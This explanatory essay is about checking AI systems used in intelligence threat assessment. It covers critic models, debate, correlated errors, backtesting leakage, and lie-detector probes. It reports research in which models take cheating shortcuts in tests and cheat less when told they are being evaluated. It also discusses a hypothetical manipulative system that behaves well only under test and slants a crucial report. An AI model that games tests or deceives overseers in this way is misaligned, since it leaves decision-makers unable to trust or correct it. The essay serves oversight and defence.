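A rival team is useful only if it could plausibly agree with the original analysts. An agency can make this more likely by choosing members for their knowledge of rocket production, including people who disagree with one another, and having them write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. Even a one-sided team may find a mistake, as Team B did when it pointed out that missile forecasts in the 1960s had been too low. The leader should then check that claim, but not treat the team's overall conclusion as an independent second opinion.

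Averaging several teams' estimates helps only when some are too high and others too low, but in 1960 all the American estimates of Soviet missiles were too high. Governments that ask several AI models the same question face a similar problem, because the models may all err in the same direction.

### A second model as critic

An agency can ask a second language model to look for faults in an AI-written assessment, and the model can read the whole report in minutes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to critique computer code written by another model. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and for naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred its critiques to people's in 63 percent of cases.

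The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones. This is encouraging for intelligence work, but a programmer can test a criticism by running the code. An analyst has to check a criticism of a threat assessment against the original documents, and a model told to find faults will usually produce some.

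### When several models agree

Three models that all report a new missile are weaker evidence than three independent witnesses, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one widely used set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

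*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar trend, with models' mistakes becoming more alike as the models became more capable. When models graded other models' answers, they also favoured models similar to themselves. A critic from a different supplier may therefore miss an error and praise the report that contains it.

Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and neither study used secret intelligence. But the likely causes of shared errors remain. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some also train them on other models' answers. Inside an agency, the models may also share errors because they read the same translated intercept or planted tender.

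A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three models each answer "Does the rival have this programme?" and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether or not the programme exists. In the first scenario, their errors are independent. In the second, something misleads all three at once in 6 percent of cases, and their other errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
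|---|---|---|
| One particular model is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of the three are wrong | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 6% |
| Probability of a programme after three warnings, starting from 10% | 99% | 60% |

A warning from one model would raise the probability from 10 to 50 percent. If the models share errors, two more that agree would raise it only to 60 percent, although the leader might expect near certainty. Thirty models would hardly be better than three, because the same 6 percent of cases would still mislead all of them.

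Disagreement can be more useful. If one model's answer casts doubt on the warning, an analyst can find out which document or assumption made the difference. An agency can also make shared errors less likely by giving the models different evidence. For example, one model could assess only the satellite pictures and another only the intercepts, with neither given the other's answer.

### Two models debating before a judge

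In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one. If so, a judge could oversee systems with more knowledge than the judge had.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about stories that the debaters, but not the judges, could read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

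| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |

Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This is reassuring, because the added persuasiveness could have helped the debater arguing for the wrong answer just as much.

The benefit of debate depends on the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate between AI models with weaker models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judges had the same information as the debaters. In every kind of task, judges were more accurate with debate than with advice from a single model that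 had to argue for a randomly chosen answer.

Judges in those experiments had little stake in the answers, whereas a leader may already have a firm view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue than after hearing from only one. The improvement was smaller among those who started out sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19.

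Debate can also make models less accurate if they discuss a question to reach a shared answer, with no separate judge. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that models often gave up a correct answer after reading another model's faulty reasoning. Accuracy sometimes fell even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Current models are much stronger than those in any of these experiments, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but an agency should still keep the debaters on opposite sides and leave the decision to a separate judge.

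The most promising use of debate in a threat assessment is to expose what a report has left out. Every sentence in the earlier summary of the invented missile plant was true, but the summary omitted the accountant's statement that the budget covered only trial castings. A debater arguing that production had not begun would have good reason to quote it. For this to work, both debaters need access to the whole archive, and the judge needs a way to confirm that each quotation is genuine, as the judges had in the experiment by Khan and his co-authors.

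Even then, an accurate quotation can come from a false document. If the rival has staged the propellant order, both debaters may accept it as real and argue only about what it means. Two copies of a manipulative model might also withhold evidence that would hurt their shared aim. And a debate between "production has begun" and "production has not begun" pushes the judge to pick a winner, even if the evidence is inconclusive.

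## Checking the system itself

Tracing sources and arranging debates take time, which a leader may not have once an alarming report arrives. A government can test the system before a crisis to learn how reliable its assessments are.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the testers give the system a case whose answer they already know. For the missile gap, they would give it only the information American agencies had in 1959 and ask how many missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers at the end of 1961. Over many cases, such tests measure how often the system raises false alarms and how often it misses real programmes. A leader needs both rates to apply Bayes' rule.

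However, a language model has probably read about the missile gap in training. Even a faint memory helps a great deal, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Suppose the 1959 evidence alone would lead the model to put the chance of more than 100 missiles at 70 percent. There were only about four, so its Brier score would be 0.49. If memory moves the estimate halfway to the truth, to 35 percent, the score improves to 0.12, which is three-quarters of the improvement from knowing the answer outright. Memory helps most with outcomes that surprised people at the time and were widely written about later, as is true of most famous intelligence failures.

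Testers often check whether a model has memorised answers by comparing its scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's data ended, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still appeared to have done so, because they knew more about the events leading up to the earlier questions and so answered those better.

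Telling a model to ignore later events does not work reliably either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) says this is because models cannot judge which of their knowledge is too recent to use. *TEMPO* (2026) describes training models to respect a cutoff date, which reduced leakage from 2–13 percent to 0.6–3.7 percent.

The test file can also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-limited search that still returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021. The choice of cases can reveal the answer too. If testers use only famous failures, a model can score well by contradicting the original estimate every time. The best cases are those the public never heard about, such as a suspicious building abroad that an agency watched for years and finally identified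 as a cement works.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a government wants to show that a system raises false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of harmless cases. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, the chance of no false alarms in n independent cases would be 0.95 to the power n. That chance is 5.1 percent for 58 cases and 4.8 percent for 59. The government therefore needs 59 harmless cases without a false alarm to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 5 percent. If the system raises one false alarm, the government needs 93 cases in total.

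| Harmless cases, all without a false alarm | False-alarm rate shown to be below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few real cases are documented well enough to test the system on. Four that could be used are the bomber gap, the missile gap, Iraq in 2002 and the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. Even if the system got all four right, that would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate is below 53 percent. Asking ten questions about each case would add little, because a system that gets one part of a case wrong will probably get other parts wrong too.

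A good system can also fail the test. One with an actual false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have a 45 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 59 cases. The government also needs a separate set of real programmes to measure how often the system misses one, because a system that never raised a warning would pass the first test.

### Assessing one's own country

A government can find many more test cases at home, where it knows the truth. It could show the system only what an outsider could see of its own factories, such as commercial satellite pictures and public tenders, and ask which of them make missiles. Dozens of ordinary factories could supply the 59 harmless cases. The government would have to keep the results secret, because they would show what a rival could work out about its factories.

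There is no widely known published trial of an AI system on this test, though an agency that ran one might not announce it. In 1951, the CIA tried something similar with people, asking a group at Yale University to describe American forces as a foreign intelligence service might. Kent, who followed the exercise as a senior CIA estimator, recounts it in *The Yale Report*. About 15 academics spent ten weeks in libraries and produced 627 pages without using any classified material. Kent guessed that their work was about 90 percent correct, but he had only gone over its conclusions quickly with one member of the team.

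The team did worse on the best-kept secret, the number of American atomic bombs. It estimated between 600 and 2,400, and favoured about 1,500. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the total for 1951 as 438. An official who later reviewed the estimate thought the error was avoidable, because the physicist responsible had missed two pieces of published information.

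The estimate was close when measured by total explosive power instead. The physicist assumed Hiroshima-sized bombs, and 1,500 of them would have totalled 30 megatons. The department's figure for 1951 is 35 megatons. The match may be luck, since the total was under 10 megatons a year earlier, but it shows why testers should decide in advance what counts as a right answer.

A system that accurately assesses its own country's military programmes may do worse on a rival that publishes far less. Testers can make the trial harder by removing information that a secretive government would have hidden. They would still learn little about bias, because a system that exaggerates foreign threats may not exaggerate its own country's weapons.

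### Consistency tests

A consistency test can reveal some kinds of bias even when nobody knows the right answer. The testers give the system the same evidence several times, change one detail, and measure how far the estimate moves. In the invented missile case, one copy of the file could include a note that the ministry expects to find production, and another a note that it expects none. The testers could also address one copy to a historian and another to a president who is about to decide on interceptors. They should also run an unchanged file many times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

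Neither the ministry's expectation nor the reader's identity is evidence about the plant, so neither should change the estimate. If the system averages 70 percent with the first note and 50 percent with the second, the difference between the notes has had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3. That is a higher ratio than the engineer's report had in the earlier example.

The effect of changing a country's name is harder to interpret, because a modest shift in a model's answers may reflect real differences between countries' records. But some models' answers shift a great deal. In one test in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o mini answered in French as a "Chinese patriot". It took the same side in every case involving Britain and China, but in only 53 percent of them after the researchers substituted the countries. The model was small and is now old, and the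 role was artificial.

The language of a file can also affect a model's output. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate a border conflict more often when they read about it in French than in English, although the highest rate was only 6.4 percent. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether language alone, without any assigned role, produces such differences, and reports a broadly similar pattern across models. An agency that compared several models in only one language could therefore miss the pattern, so it should also test intercepts in both the original language and translation.

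A system that makes the same mistake every time can still pass these tests. A manipulative system that tries to alarm every reader would also look consistent.

### A record for each version

An agency should record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome, along with the model's version, instructions and settings, and the documents it read. It should keep every run, so that an official cannot run the system ten times and pass on only the most alarming answer. Recording forecasts in advance also avoids testing the model on outcomes it may remember from training. Zhang and Stadie point out that a model with no search tools and no later training cannot have seen an outcome that came after its training data ended.

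The agency needs a separate record for each version because an update can change a system's behaviour. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test environment that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 took a shortcut in 57 percent of runs, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 34 percent.

When a new version of the AI system arrives, the agency can ask both versions every open question on the same day, using the same documents. If the old version gives a 30 percent chance of production at a plant and the new one gives 60 percent, the difference comes from the change in software. Without that comparison, a leader might mistake the increase for alarming news about the rival.

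The main weakness of such a record is that it grows slowly, and the agency may replace a version of the system before its long-term forecasts resolve. The agency can get results sooner by adding short-term questions, such as whether motors will leave the plant by rail in the next 30 days. Twenty of these a month would produce 240 results in a year. They would measure the system's accuracy and calibration on forecasts a month ahead, which is only weak evidence of how well it forecasts several years ahead.

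### Looking for lies inside the model

Researchers are also trying to detect when a model lies, meaning it asserts something it believes to be false. One tool is a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. Developers train the probe on examples of lies and honest answers, and it then scores new answers. Other methods include asking the model follow-up questions and having a second model read the conversation.

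These detectors work best on the kinds of lies that researchers know how to produce. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.50. Three detectors that did not read the model's reasoning scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to hide something. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

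*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop. The chance that a detector would score a random lie above a random honest answer was 95 percent for kinds of lies it had trained on and 70 to 75 percent for new kinds.

One reason is that a probe may learn to recognise something that merely accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, so a probe that tracked obedience would mistake the truth for a lie. All eight failed at least one of three such tests, but a new probe that the researchers built passed all three.

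Detectors also scored well in a July 2026 contest. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, reports that the leading entries scored about 0.97 and 0.95 on Hopkins and colleagues' measure, using the contest's validation data. But most of the lies in the contest were false factual claims that a judge could check, and the group warns that detectors are largely untested on omission and distorted reporting. The misleading summary of the missile plant contained no false sentence, so a lie detector might not have flagged it.

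The newest figures, from November, are less encouraging. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) set six detectors to flag only 1 percent of honest answers, since an agency could not investigate many false accusations. No detector caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any of the four models tested.

Even that detector would help a little. If a leader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a warning is a lie, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.7 percent. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance that the better system would warn regardless of the evidence left the probability of a programme at 60 percent. A clean result would raise that probability to about 71 percent, still below the 80 percent threshold for bombing the plant.

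A model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working out an answer, is also becoming a less dependable guide, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

### If the system behaves well only when tested

A manipulative system could defeat much of this testing by behaving well whenever it might be under test, then slanting a report that mattered. The government could then learn nothing about manipulation from 59 clean results, or even 59,000, because the system would pass as easily as an honest one.

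There is some evidence that models behave differently in tests. When peralice added a sentence telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, awareness of a possible test appeared to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema points out that this does not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. A model may also cheat less in a declared test simply because it infers that the testers object to cheating.

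An agency can make tests and real work hard to tell apart by slipping known-answer cases into the system's ordinary work and undisclosed real cases into its tests. A system that behaves well whenever it might be under test would then have to behave well all the time. This is a strong safeguard for routine reports but a weaker one for national emergencies, which an agency cannot easily stage. A system that waited for an emergency to misbehave might never face a convincing test.

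A government can also buy AI assessors from separate suppliers. If each of two systems independently had a 5 percent chance of a hidden aim, the chance that both had one would be 0.25 percent. An engineer who tampered with one company's model would usually have no access to the other's. The two systems may still make the same errors, so their agreement is better protection against tampering than against unintended errors.

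The remaining reply is that the government can prevent those who gain from alarm from influencing the system, which does not depend on catching a fault in it. An air force that wants interceptors should not choose the documents the system reads or decide which of its answers reach the leader. A company that sells interceptors should not supply the system, and developers should not train it on ratings from officials who want interceptors. Issuing a warning should not bring the system more computing power or wider access. The people who test the system should not depend for promotion on the office that uses it, as the head of Israel's devil's advocate unit did.

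These rules reduce the opportunities and rewards for exaggeration, but they cannot remove an aim that a system has already acquired in training. They also do not prevent honest mistakes. In 1960, the US Army and Navy had nothing to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles, yet their estimate was still far too high.
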